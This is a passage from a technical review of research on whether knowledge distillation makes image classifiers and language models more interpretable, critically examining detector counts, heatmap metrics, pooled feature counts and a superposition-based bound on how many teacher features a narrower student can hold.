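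4. Count the unit as a detector for the concept if the IoU is above a cutoff, which Han and colleagues set at 0.05.

A cutoff of 0.05 is lenient. If a unit's active regions and the dog regions have the same total area, an overlap of about 10% of that area is enough to make the unit a dog detector. Bau and colleagues used an even lower cutoff of 0.04, but they also had people check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people had already found interpretable, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written for those units.

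They also showed that the count depends on how features line up with individual neurons. When they randomly rotated that layer, which needn't change the network's outputs, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. A student could therefore gain detectors just because its features line up better with single neurons, even if it has the same features as the control. That would help someone who studies neurons one at a time, but it would matter much less to someone who looks for directions with a sparse autoencoder.

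The count also tends to be higher for wider layers. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced many more detected concepts at about the same accuracy. Therefore, a student and a larger teacher are not comparable on this measure.

### More detectors in the student

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their main experiment the teacher was a larger ResNet-34, the temperature was 4, and the labels and the teacher had equal weight. They dissected the last convolutional layer and averaged the results over three training runs:

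| Training | All detectors | Unique | Object | Scene | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 275 | 162 | 146 | 41 | 69.94% |
| Label smoothing | 219 | 153 | 107 | 45 | 70.13% |
| Distillation | 312 | 166 | 155 | 74 | 70.80% |
| Self-distillation | 316 | 169 | 173 | 46 | 70.63% |
| Attention transfer | 287 | 158 | 163 | 35 | 70.52% |
| Factor transfer | 304 | 172 | 162 | 32 | 71.40% |
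| Contrastive distillation | 283 | 156 | 156 | 34 | 70.68% |
| Self-supervised distillation | 310 | 164 | 162 | 63 | 70.09% |

The bottom four methods transfer more than the teacher's outputs. In attention transfer, the student matches the teacher's activation maps averaged over channels. Factor transfer uses a compressed version of the teacher's features. Contrastive distillation makes the two networks' representations of the same image more alike than their representations of different images. Self-supervised distillation adds signals from a task that needs no labels.

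Every kind of distillation produced more detectors than the control. Adding output matching to each of the four methods with the fewest detectors raised its count further. The student from the main experiment also had more detectors one stage earlier in the network (52 against 37), and it still had more when the researchers varied the activation threshold and the IoU cutoff.

Gains were often larger in other architectures. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-34 student had 329 detectors and its control had 267. For MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, the figures were 655 and 348. Self-distillation raised the count in an EfficientNet-B2 from 129 to 882. The control may have trained badly, since the increase is so large, but Han and colleagues report no accuracies for these networks, so it's hard to tell.

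In the main experiment, the number of unique detectors rose only from 162 to 166. Bau and colleagues use "unique detectors" to mean the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. By that definition, nearly all of the student's extra detectors duplicate concepts that other units already cover. Han and colleagues describe a unique detector differently, as a unit that matches only one concept. By their definition, most of the extra detectors match several concepts, which is closer to polysemanticity than to clean features, though the concepts may be related, such as "dog" and "head". Attention transfer and contrastive distillation lowered the unique count. MobileNetV2 is stronger evidence for distillation, because its unique detectors rose from 244 to 351.

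Han and colleagues emphasize objects, but the main experiment's net gain of 37 detectors consists of 33 more for scenes and only 9 more for objects, minus losses in other categories, mostly object parts and materials. Self-distillation fits their emphasis much better, with 27 more object detectors and 5 more scene detectors than the control.

Chen and Calvet (2025) ran the published code for a blog post, *Knowledge Distillation*, but they dissected only a distilled network, using a reduced set of images and a threshold lowered to 0.001. Without a control, their result can't confirm or contradict the original comparison.

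### Do students learn which classes are alike?

Han and colleagues think that the number of detectors increases because the teacher passes on information about which classes are similar. If the image shows a Border Collie or a German shepherd, the teacher gives some probability to other breeds of dog. Training a student to match these outputs encourages it to learn what dogs have in common, so its units may respond to whole dogs. Label smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike, which is consistent with the network having 39 fewer object detectors when it was used.

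Scene detectors are harder to explain this way. Broden's scene labels cover whole images, so a unit matches one only if it responds over a fairly large part of many images. Han and colleagues suggest that the student's units respond to entire objects and some of the background. But stronger label smoothing, with a weight of 0.5, raised the number of scene detectors to 81, more than distillation did, even though smoothed labels contain no information about similar classes. Plausibly, softer targets of any kind produce scene detectors, while information about similar classes mostly helps the network keep its object detectors.

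Their direct evidence that students learn class similarity is an entropy measurement. They grouped the ImageNet classes into 66 categories, such as dogs, and measured how widely each network spread its output among the classes in the correct category. The averages were 2.8986 for the control, 2.9041 for the student and 2.6040 for label smoothing. The student's average is only 0.2% higher than the control's. This student was trained with the same weight on the teacher as the one with 312 detectors, but at a temperature of 1. Students trained with those settings averaged 277 detectors, two more than the control.

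The entropy figures are also hard to reconcile. The control's average entropy over all 1,000 classes was 0.4851, but the reported entropy within the correct category is several times that. A network that is confident and right puts nearly all of its probability within the correct category, so the entropy there can't be so much larger than the total. The two measurements must use different normalizations, which makes the tiny difference between student and control even harder to interpret.

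Han and colleagues also tried to vary the amount of similarity information by training the teacher with label smoothing and distilling from it at temperatures of 1, 2 and 4. Based on earlier work, they expected higher temperatures to pass on more information about similar classes, and the number of detectors did rise with temperature. But it also tended to rise with temperature for an ordinary teacher, and temperature changes which errors dominate training. Shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the similarity information while keeping the targets equally soft.

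### Does higher accuracy explain the gain?

The student in the main experiment was 0.86 percentage points more accurate than the control. Label smoothing raised accuracy slightly but removed 56 detectors, which suggests that the student's higher accuracy doesn't explain its extra detectors. A similar result appears outside distillation in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, where adding batch normalization (a method that rescales activations during training) raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

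The best evidence is in Han and colleagues' appendix, where they vary the temperature and the weight on the teacher. These are the detector counts, with accuracy in brackets:

| Weight on teacher | $T=1$ | $T=4$ | $T=8$ | $T=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 285 (70.61%) | 292 (70.62%) | 285 (70.64%) | 295 (70.64%) |
| 0.5 | 277 (71.17%) | 311 (70.80%) | 330 (70.77%) | 343 (70.85%) |
| 0.9 | 310 (70.87%) | 298 (69.59%) | 318 (68.91%) | 325 (69.54%) |

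All twelve settings gave more detectors than the control's 275, but the most accurate setting gave the fewest of the twelve. Across the table, the correlation between accuracy and detector count is about −0.2. With a weight of 0.9 and a temperature of 16, students were 0.4 points less accurate than the control and had 50 more detectors. This is close to the comparison at equal accuracy that most studies lack, and it is strong evidence that the extra detectors don't come from higher accuracy. Results from the label-smoothed teacher support the same conclusion, because its students lost accuracy as they gained detectors.

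The table also shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. Han and colleagues write that they report the setting with the highest test accuracy, which in their table is $T=1$ with a weight of 0.5. By this rule, the headline comparison would have been 277 against 275. The gains at a weight of 0.1 are also modest, ranging from 10 to 20 with no clear trend. Without figures for the spread between training runs, it's difficult to say how much of that is noise.

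Another possible explanation is that the teacher learned from more data. This probably doesn't apply to Han and colleagues' main experiment, where teacher and student both learned from ImageNet. But it does affect an earlier comparison by Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, which also used controls with the student's architecture. Its students learned to match the features in one of the teacher's later layers. Its "visual concepts" are unnamed small image patches that could take much less noise than the average background patch before the network's features changed noticeably.

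On photographs of birds, a student with the VGG-16 architecture had about 44 such patches on the bird and its control had about 23, but the teacher had already been trained on ImageNet. When Cheng and colleagues used a teacher trained only on the bird photographs, the student had about 30, so two-thirds of the gap disappeared. With a much deeper network, ResNet-152, the control had slightly more patches than the student in all three layers they tested, even though the teacher had been trained on ImageNet. Their count also measures how much of the object a network relies on rather than how many different things it recognizes, because ten patches on one wing count as ten concepts.

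### Three further tests of the student

Han and colleagues ran three quantitative tests that don't depend on Broden. Distilled networks did better on all three, but the tests measure the quality of explanations for single predictions rather than what the networks' units represent.

In one test, Han and colleagues used artificial images from *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), each of which comes with a correct heatmap. The heatmap divides the image into the background, the parts that show where the object is, and the parts that distinguish its class from the others. The researchers marked the pixels that most affected each network's output and compared them with the correct heatmap. Precision was 0.35 for the student and 0.30 for the control, and recall was 0.58 and 0.50, respectively. The networks trained for only four epochs on 6,400 images,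 and a teacher may help most in such a short run. The researchers don't report whether the student was also more accurate.

Another test, DiffROAR, comes from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), who introduced it in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* It checks whether the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest really carry the most information. A researcher trains one new network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels, and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones. The score is the accuracy with top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy with bottom-ranked pixels, so a random ranking scores about zero. Self-distilled networks scored higher than controls on three image datasets:

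| Dataset | Control | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 4.39 |
| MNIST | 18.36 | 22.32 |

A better score makes this kind of heatmap somewhat more trustworthy. But Shah and colleagues found that such heatmaps can be badly misleading in ordinary networks. They made images with a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The heatmaps highlighted both halves, apparently because the digit was in the other half in other training images.

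The remaining test used BERT, a language model, to sort film reviews into four grades from very negative to very positive. The student and the control had three layers and the teacher had twelve. Han and colleagues scored how much each word contributed to the model's answer and compared these scores with human labels of words as positive or negative. The student's scores matched the labels 72.2% of the time and the control's 67.7%. With six layers, the rates were 72.2% and 66.8%. Accuracy is a more serious confound here than on ImageNet, since the three-layer student classified 51.6% of reviews correctly and the control only 48.4%. Each model's word scores also cover only the reviews it classified correctly, so the two sets of scores may come from different reviews.

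### Heatmaps that get worse

In September 2026, Czufarow and Babin reported less favourable results. They distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 with five combinations of temperature and weight on the teacher. They tested two kinds of heatmap on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap by combining the activation maps in the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its influence on the chosen class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heatmap by a pixel-level map to show finer detail.

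They scored both kinds with two metrics. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total heat that falls on the object. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $N$ hottest pixels that lie on the object, where $N$ is the number of pixels the object covers.

| $T$, weight on teacher | Accuracy | Coarse mass | Coarse rank | Fine mass | Fine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 73.31% | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
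| 1, 0.5 | 73.95% | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| 4, 0.5 | 73.35% | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| 10, 0.5 | 73.37% | 0.084 | 0.096 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| 4, 0.1 | 74.02% | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.186 | 0.213 |
| 4, 0.9 | 71.63% | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.159 |

Of the fine-grained scores, only the mass score fell in all five settings, by 8% to 20%. Czufarow and Babin stress this decline, but the fine-grained rank score rose by about 5% in two of the settings.

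The mass score and the rank score can move in opposite directions when faint heat spreads over the background. Suppose an object covers two pixels of a six-pixel image, with heat of 5 and 1 on the object and 2, 0, 0 and 0 elsewhere. The mass score is 6/8, or 0.75, and the rank score is 0.5, because only one of the two hottest pixels is on the object. If the heat changes to 3 and 3 on the object and 2, 2, 1 and 1 elsewhere, the mass score falls to 0.5 and the rank score rises to 1. The mass score depends on how the researcher rescales the heatmap. Czufarow and Babin subtract the lowest value from every pixel, which can change the share of heat on the object but not the ranking of the pixels.

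The comparison itself has bigger problems. The students started from pretrained weights and trained for 15 more epochs, while the baseline seems to be the pretrained network with no further training. Fifteen more epochs on labels alone might have changed the heatmaps too. The baseline's scores are also unstable. In a separate experiment with twelve teacher–student pairs, an undistilled ResNet-34 with the same accuracy got a coarse rank score of 0.049, compared with 0.100 in the first. The student of the ResNet-152 scored about the same in both experiments (0.094 and 0.093), so distillation nearly doubled the score in one and lowered it by 7% in the other. Fine mass fell in both experiments, but in EfficientNet-B0 students it rose by about a third with every teacher.

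Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a small classifier, MobileNetV3, on 50 ImageNet classes with five different weights on the teacher, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (teacher only), and repeated each setting five times. Two of their four measures test whether a heatmap falls on the object, and the other two test whether deleting the pixels it highlights hurts the network's predictions. The label-only networks scored best on all four, although the teacher-only students were the most accurate. Accuracy and detector counts also sometimes move in opposite directions, but this time the distilled networks had worse heatmaps. The study covers a single teacher–student pair at an unusually high temperature of 50, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary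 settings.

One reason for such mixed results may be that students partly copy their teacher's heatmaps, good or bad. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps on 5,000 images in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* In most cases, the distilled student's heatmap was more similar to the teacher's than an independently trained student's was, even when distillation matched only the teacher's outputs. Czufarow and Babin's vision transformers are an extreme example. After distillation from a larger vision transformer, the student's four heatmap scores were all within about 0.001 of the teacher's, and its fine mass score fell from 0.069 to 0.032. But copying can't explain all the results, because Wilfling and colleagues' teacher had better heatmaps than its students on three of the four measures.

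### From a heatmap to a mechanism

A heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the output, but not what the network detects there or how later layers use that information. Two networks might produce the same heatmap highlighting a dog's head, one because it detects the shape of the ears and the other because it detects the texture of the fur. These networks would make different mistakes on a shaved dog.

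Some heatmaps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed almost the same and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Czufarow and Babin's fine-grained scores rely on Guided Grad-CAM, so a lower score may be weak evidence about the student's internals. This criticism is not conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the outcome of such checks depends on the images, and the pixel-level method behind Guided Grad-CAM passes a modified version of the checks.

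Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging heatmaps by eye, because a heatmap can outline an object convincingly even when the network has random weights. Judging by eye is still common in work on distillation. *AgriKD* (2026), for instance, concludes that distillation made a leaf-disease classifier more interpretable because the student's heatmaps look more compact than the baseline's on sample images.

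Concept detectors come somewhat closer to describing a mechanism, because they identify a unit and something it responds to. But a unit that responds to streets is counted even if it contributes to no predictions, and two networks with the same detectors could combine them in completely different ways. A simple way to find out whether the student uses its extra scene detectors would be to ablate them and check which classes it then gets wrong.

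## How many features distilled image classifiers use

Han and colleagues could count detectors only for concepts that people had labelled. Kang and Kim took features from the networks' own activations and found that students use fewer of them per image than controls do. But they counted the features of 20 networks together, so the count would also be lower if students resembled one another more than controls do. In earlier work, Cheng and colleagues counted the image patches a network relies on and usually found that students rely on more patches than controls do.

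### The Interaction Tensor

Kang and Kim trained 20 ResNet-18 controls, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100. The students learned at a temperature of 2, with a weight of 0.85 on the teacher and 0.15 on the labels. The method for comparing all 60 networks comes from Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. It produces a table, the Interaction Tensor, with a yes or no for every combination of network, image and feature:

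1. Run the images through each network and record the activations in the penultimate layer.
2. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. These are the principal components. Keep the first 50 and describe each image by its position along them.
3. Compare components across networks. If two of them rise and fall together over the images (or one rises as the other falls), put them in the same cluster. Each cluster counts as one feature, and a component that matches no other forms its own cluster.
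4. Rescale each component so that its largest value is 1, and call it active on an image if its value exceeds a threshold.
5. Enter a yes if the network has a component in the cluster and that component is active on the image.

The clustering matters because networks with different starting weights can store the same information in different directions. In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, 20 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 had a total of 1,000 components, which formed 680 clusters. A few of these features appeared in a large share of the images, but most appeared in only a few.

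### Fewer features, and more of the teacher's

On average, an image activated about 71 features in Kang and Kim's controls, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. The controls had many features that appeared in only a few images. Students and teachers had fewer of these rare features, and their other features appeared in more images. Kang and Kim conclude that soft targets regularize features by discouraging the student from learning patterns specific to a few images.

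Students shared 170 features with the teachers and 132 with the controls, while controls and teachers shared only 96. So the students shared more features with a much deeper network than with networks of their own architecture. This fits Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding that students' representations resemble their teacher's even when the students are trained to match only its outputs.

The teachers used 59 features and were themselves trained without a teacher, so a low count doesn't require soft targets and may simply come with higher accuracy.

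Kang and Kim also compared the number of active features with the probability the network gave the correct class. When that probability was high, students used fewer features than controls, but on difficult images they used somewhat more. All three kinds of network used more features for confident predictions, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. To explain the difference, Kang and Kim suggest, without testing the idea, that a wheel may be enough to recognize a car among ten classes, while distinguishing a beaver from an otter takes several features.

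### Twenty networks in one count

The figure of 71 features on an image is more than any single network can use, because each has only 50 components. It is this high because Kang and Kim first combined the tables of the 20 networks of each kind, marking a feature as present in an image if at least one of the 20 used it.

A small example with two networks of each kind shows how this can mislead:

| | Network 1 uses | Network 2 uses | Pooled count | Average per network |
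|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | A, B, C | C, D, E | 5 | 3 |
| Students | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 |

The pooled count is lower for the students, even though each student uses more features than each control, because the count also depends on how much the networks' features overlap.

Overlap might account for the whole difference between 71 and 60. Jiang and colleagues counted the highest 10% of values as active, which is about 5 of the 50 components per network and image. Kang and Kim don't report their threshold. If they applied the same rule to each kind of network separately, all three kinds would have to average five active components. Twenty networks would then have about 100 active components per image. These would belong to 71 different features in the controls and 60 in the students, so each active feature would appear in about 1.4 controls or 1.7 students. If one threshold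 covered all 60 networks, the averages could differ, and some of the drop might come from individual students using fewer features.

The same objection applies to the drop in rare features. Suppose that any network with a certain feature uses it on 10% of images. If only one control has the feature, it appears in 10% of images in the pooled table. If all 20 students have it, and each uses it on a slightly different 10%, it appears in more than 10%, and would appear in 88% if those sets of images were independent. A group of similar networks will therefore seem to have fewer rare features, even if each network has just as many.

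There are good reasons to think that students resemble one another. Lanzillotta and colleagues found this directly in image classifiers, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with averaged outputs also supports it. Higher accuracy may also make networks more alike. Jiang and colleagues trained some networks on 45,000 images and others on 10,000, which gave accuracies of 84.5% and 67.9% respectively. The components of the more accurate networks matched one another better. Kang and Kim's students would probably be even more alike if they all learned from the same teacher, but it's unclear whether they did.

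Counting each network's features before pooling, with the same threshold for all networks, would settle most of this. Plotting the pooled count against the number of networks, from one to 20, would also help. The first point would give the number of features per network, and the slope would show how much the networks differ.

### What a principal component means

Even a reliable count of components might be a poor measure of how easy a network is to interpret. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in random images that shared a single feature, whether the feature was common or rare. The most common features appeared in many classes. Combinations of features were more meaningful, since images that shared most of their features tended to look alike. In one case, several different pictures of frogs had exactly the same features.

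Principal components are also a poor way to separate features in superposition, because they must be at right angles to each other. A network that stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane has only two principal components, and at least one of them must mix several features. Sixty such mixtures wouldn't necessarily be easier to interpret than 71.

Fifty components may be too few for CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues chose this number because the last layer could classify CIFAR-10 images as accurately from 50 components as from the full activations, and they recommended the same check for other networks. Kang and Kim also kept 50 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and don't report the check. Placing the average activations of 100 classes equally far apart requires 99 dimensions, so the discarded components could contain a lot of information about the classes.

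### Soft targets from a network's own mistakes

Kang and Kim then tried to get the same effect without a teacher. In their method, Confusion Distillation, a network records how often it mistakes each class for every other class, and these rates become its soft targets. The network alternates between training on these targets and training on labels alone. As in label smoothing, all images of a class get the same target, but the target also reflects which classes are similar. The rates were a fairly good substitute for a teacher's average probabilities for each class. For the wrong classes, a label-trained network's mistake rates had a correlation of about 0.85 with the teacher's averages.

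After 200 epochs, Confusion Distillation had raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.86% to 76.85%. The total number of features fell only from 336 to 330, and the average feature was active on 3,021 images instead of 2,724. Kang and Kim also report that the network used fewer features per image, but this doesn't fit their other figures. Multiplying the number of features by the average number of images per feature gives about 915,000 activations for the control and 997,000 for Confusion Distillation. Over the same images, that is about 9% more features per image. Unless the figures cover different features or images, Confusion Distillation did not reproduce the drop seen in students.

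### Counting the patches a network relies on

Cheng and colleagues measured how much of the input a network can lose without changing its internal features. They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and added random noise to it, with a separate strength $\sigma_i$ for each patch. They then searched for the strengths that minimize

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\sum_i H_i, \qquad H_i=\log\sigma_i+\tfrac12\log(2\pi e).$$

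Here $f(x)$ is a layer's activations for the original image, $f(x')$ is its activations for the noisy one, and $\delta^2$ adjusts for how sensitive the layer is to noise. The first term penalizes changes in the activations, and the second rewards noise. The layer depends on patches with a low $H_i$, because even weak noise there changes the activations. A patch counts as a "visual concept" if its $H_i$ is more than 0.2 below the background average (0.25 for AlexNet). This threshold is lenient, since a difference of 0.2 on this logarithmic scale means the noise is only about 18% weaker than on a typical background patch.

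They used this count to test three hypotheses:

- A student has more concepts on the object and fewer in the background than a control.
- A student learns its concepts at about the same time, while a control learns them one after another. To test this, the researchers found the epoch at which each image had the most concepts on the object, and added up how far the weights had moved by then.
- A student takes fewer detours, meaning that it discards fewer of the concepts it learns along the way.

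They used feature distillation, and the results for VGG-16 on photographs of birds fit all three hypotheses:

| Measure | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts on the bird | 43.8 | 22.5 |
| Concepts in the background | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Average weight movement | 0.64 | 2.38 |
| Variance of weight movement across images | 0.06 | 4.98 |
| Share of learned concepts kept to the end | 66% | 50% |

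Other results are less consistent. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, students had more background concepts than controls in at least 10 of 14 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teachers' earlier training on ImageNet led them to pass on concepts for many irrelevant categories. They explain exceptions to the second hypothesis by saying that the networks were shallow, but students using ResNet-50, a deeper network, also needed more weight movement than their controls in all three layers tested on the bird images.

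The teachers' earlier training on ImageNet seems to account for most of the gap in concepts on the bird, and it could also explain why students learned faster and more directly. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 without a teacher. This network also learned concepts on the object faster, and with fewer detours, than a network trained from scratch.

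### Matching features and matching outputs

The follow-up also limits the original explanation to feature distillation. Zhang and colleagues argue that a teacher's outputs contain too few numbers to carry much information about its features, and that matching outputs mainly focuses the student's training on images that are easy for the teacher to classify.

They tested this on the ten largest categories of MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The students matched the teacher's ten outputs by least squares, which resembles ordinary distillation at a very high temperature. They had fewer concepts on the object than the controls in all four architectures:

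| Architecture | Student, object | Control, object | Student, background | Control, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.0 | 41.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| VGG-16 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| VGG-19 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

On the bird photographs, where the teacher has 200 outputs, students that matched those outputs did have more concepts on the object than the controls. Zhang and colleagues think this is because 200 outputs carry more information about the teacher's features. But not all the extra concepts were relevant. With a VGG-16 teacher trained only on the bird photographs, the student had 29.8 concepts on the bird and the control had 23.3, but these made up 63% of the student's concepts and 71% of the control's. This implies roughly 17 background concepts for the student and 10 for the control.

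Feature distillation doesn't reliably remove irrelevant concepts either. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers on Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, and measured the last convolutional layer, students averaged about 3.2 more concepts on the object than controls and 0.9 more in the background. In two of the six comparisons, students had a smaller share of their concepts on the object than controls did. These studies provide much stronger evidence that distillation adds relevant concepts than that it removes irrelevant ones, and mostly for students that match the teacher's internal features.

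### Fewer features or more?

A student could have fewer features than a control and still rely on more patches of the image, so the patch counts don't contradict Kang and Kim. For example, a control might have separate features for a beak, a wing and a branch, while the student has one feature that depends on the whole bird.

Kang and Kim's count is a weak test of Mobahi and colleagues' kernel theory, which predicts that distillation leaves fewer components. The count appears to support the prediction, but every network gets exactly 50 components, however many it needs. Checking how many components each network needs to keep its accuracy would be a more direct test.

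The pooled count is even less suited to testing Allen-Zhu and Li's prediction that students learn more features. If each control learns one of two features per class at random, 20 controls will almost certainly learn both between them, so their pooled count will already be at its maximum. If every student learned both features, the number of features per network would double but the pooled count wouldn't change.

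The overlap between students and teachers fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory better than the kernel theory, in which a student can't acquire new features from its teacher. Cheng and colleagues' results also seem to fit Allen-Zhu and Li's theory better, since students relied on parts of the object that controls ignored. But those students were trained to match their teachers' internal features, and the teachers usually had extra training data. The MSCOCO students, which matched only outputs, showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The image studies give decent evidence that students take on their teacher's features, but little about whether each student ends up with more or fewer features.

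Measurements on individual language models make it more plausible that a student can become both sparser and more like its teacher. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* found that distilled students had few strong interactions between words, and that these overlapped more with the teacher's strongest interactions than those of undistilled students did. Pooling can't produce this result, because each model was measured separately. But interactions describe effects on the output, so a student could have fewer strong interactions without having fewer internal features.

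## What a narrower student does with the teacher's features

Students seem to learn many of their teacher's features, but most have fewer dimensions to represent them in. A layer's width is the number of dimensions in its activations, and a student with an eighth of its teacher's width has to drop some features or let their directions overlap more. Dropping features would leave fewer to study without making the rest harder to interpret, but more overlap would make neurons more polysemantic.

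When features are rare, a network usually makes fewer errors by overlapping them than by ignoring some. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, a network with one dimension for two features that each occur with probability $p$. If the network stores only one feature, it makes an error whenever the other occurs, which averages $p$ errors per input. If it stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, it reads both correctly unless they occur together. In that case they cancel and it misses both, which averages $2p^2$ errors per input. For features that occur in 1% of inputs, overlap reduces the average from 0.01 errors per input to 0.0002.

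*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how this affects neurons. A network with 40 neurons was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature occurred in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron handled a single feature, so the network left out most features. When each occurred in 1% of inputs, some neurons were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were.

Features seem to overlap in language models too. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models that either kept only the most frequent features or kept all of them with overlapping directions. When the models kept all the features, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. They then examined four families of ordinary language models, including Pythia, treating each token as a feature. The tokens' directions in the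 output layer overlapped about as much as the toy model predicted, and the part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to width to the power −0.91. Wider models in these families also have more layers, so width may not explain the whole trend. These results don't depend on a teacher, so narrow networks trained on plain text probably have overlapping features as well.

### A bound on the number of features

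Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate how many of the teacher's features fit into a student. They start from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. If at most $k$ of $n$ entries are nonzero, the number of measurements has to be at least proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already applied this result to features. If each feature is inactive on a share $\alpha$ of inputs, about $(1-\alpha)n$ features are active at once, so the necessary width is proportional to $n(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. Sarkar and Deka set the unknown constant of proportionality to 1 and conclude that a student of width $d$ can hold at most $d\cdot g(\alpha)$ features, where

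$$g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

They applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. An SAE trained on layer 12 had 28,665 features in regular use, of which about 218 (0.76%) were active on an average token. This makes $\alpha$ 0.9924 and $g$ $1/(0.0076\times4.88)$, or about 27. A student of width 128 would therefore keep about 3,446 features and lose the other 25,219. Keeping them all would take a width of about 1,065.

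To turn lost features into a loss, Sarkar and Deka rank the features by importance and add up the contributions of those that don't fit:

$$L^*(d)=\sum_{i=F_d+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2].$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in the teacher, $F_d$ is the number that fit into a student of width $d$, $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is its importance. For Pythia, importance is measured by the average squared activation of an SAE entry, which needn't match how much the model's output depends on that entry.

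The bound relies on three assumptions: the features are sparse, the student keeps the most important ones and loses the rest completely, and the student's width is its main limit. Sparsity is the safest assumption, though the formula uses one average value for features that occur at very different rates. The assumption of a sharp cutoff matters most for interpretability. It implies that the width-128 student packs 27 features into each dimension, so its neurons would be no more crowded than the teacher's, which has 28 per dimension. If the student instead kept every feature, as the results of Liu and colleagues suggest, it would have 224 per dimension. Shi and colleagues explain that even in the toy model behind the cutoff, some features of intermediate importance share dimensions instead of being simply kept or dropped.

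The exact numbers also depend on choices that have little to do with the student. If the constant of proportionality were 2 instead of 1, the student would keep half as many features. The critical width of 1,065 is $k\ln(F/k)$, where $F$ is the total number of features and $k=218$ is the number active at once, which depends strongly on the SAE's sparsity penalty. With $F$ fixed, halving $k$ would lower the critical width to about 610, and doubling it would raise the width to about 1,830.

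Borrowing the formula from compressed sensing has another problem. Compressed sensing algorithms solve an optimization problem for every input, while a layer reads the previous layer's features with a fixed linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that has to work for every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A real student might therefore read fewer features accurately than the bound allows. It might also represent more features approximately, which may be good enough for predicting text.

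### Five students of different widths

Sarkar and Deka distilled Pythia-410M into five students, all with 24 layers, at a temperature of 2. The observed loss is the divergence from the teacher, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) per token:

| Width | Features kept, by the formula | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
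| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The theory predicts the correct order of the students' losses, but so would any theory in which wider students do better. The predicted losses are in different units from the observed ones, so Sarkar and Deka multiply them by 8.97 and add 0.623. The rescaled predictions explain 99.3% of the variance in the observed losses. This is weak support for the theory, because the fit has two free constants and only five points. A power law with three constants that doesn't use the SAE measurements explains 99.8%.

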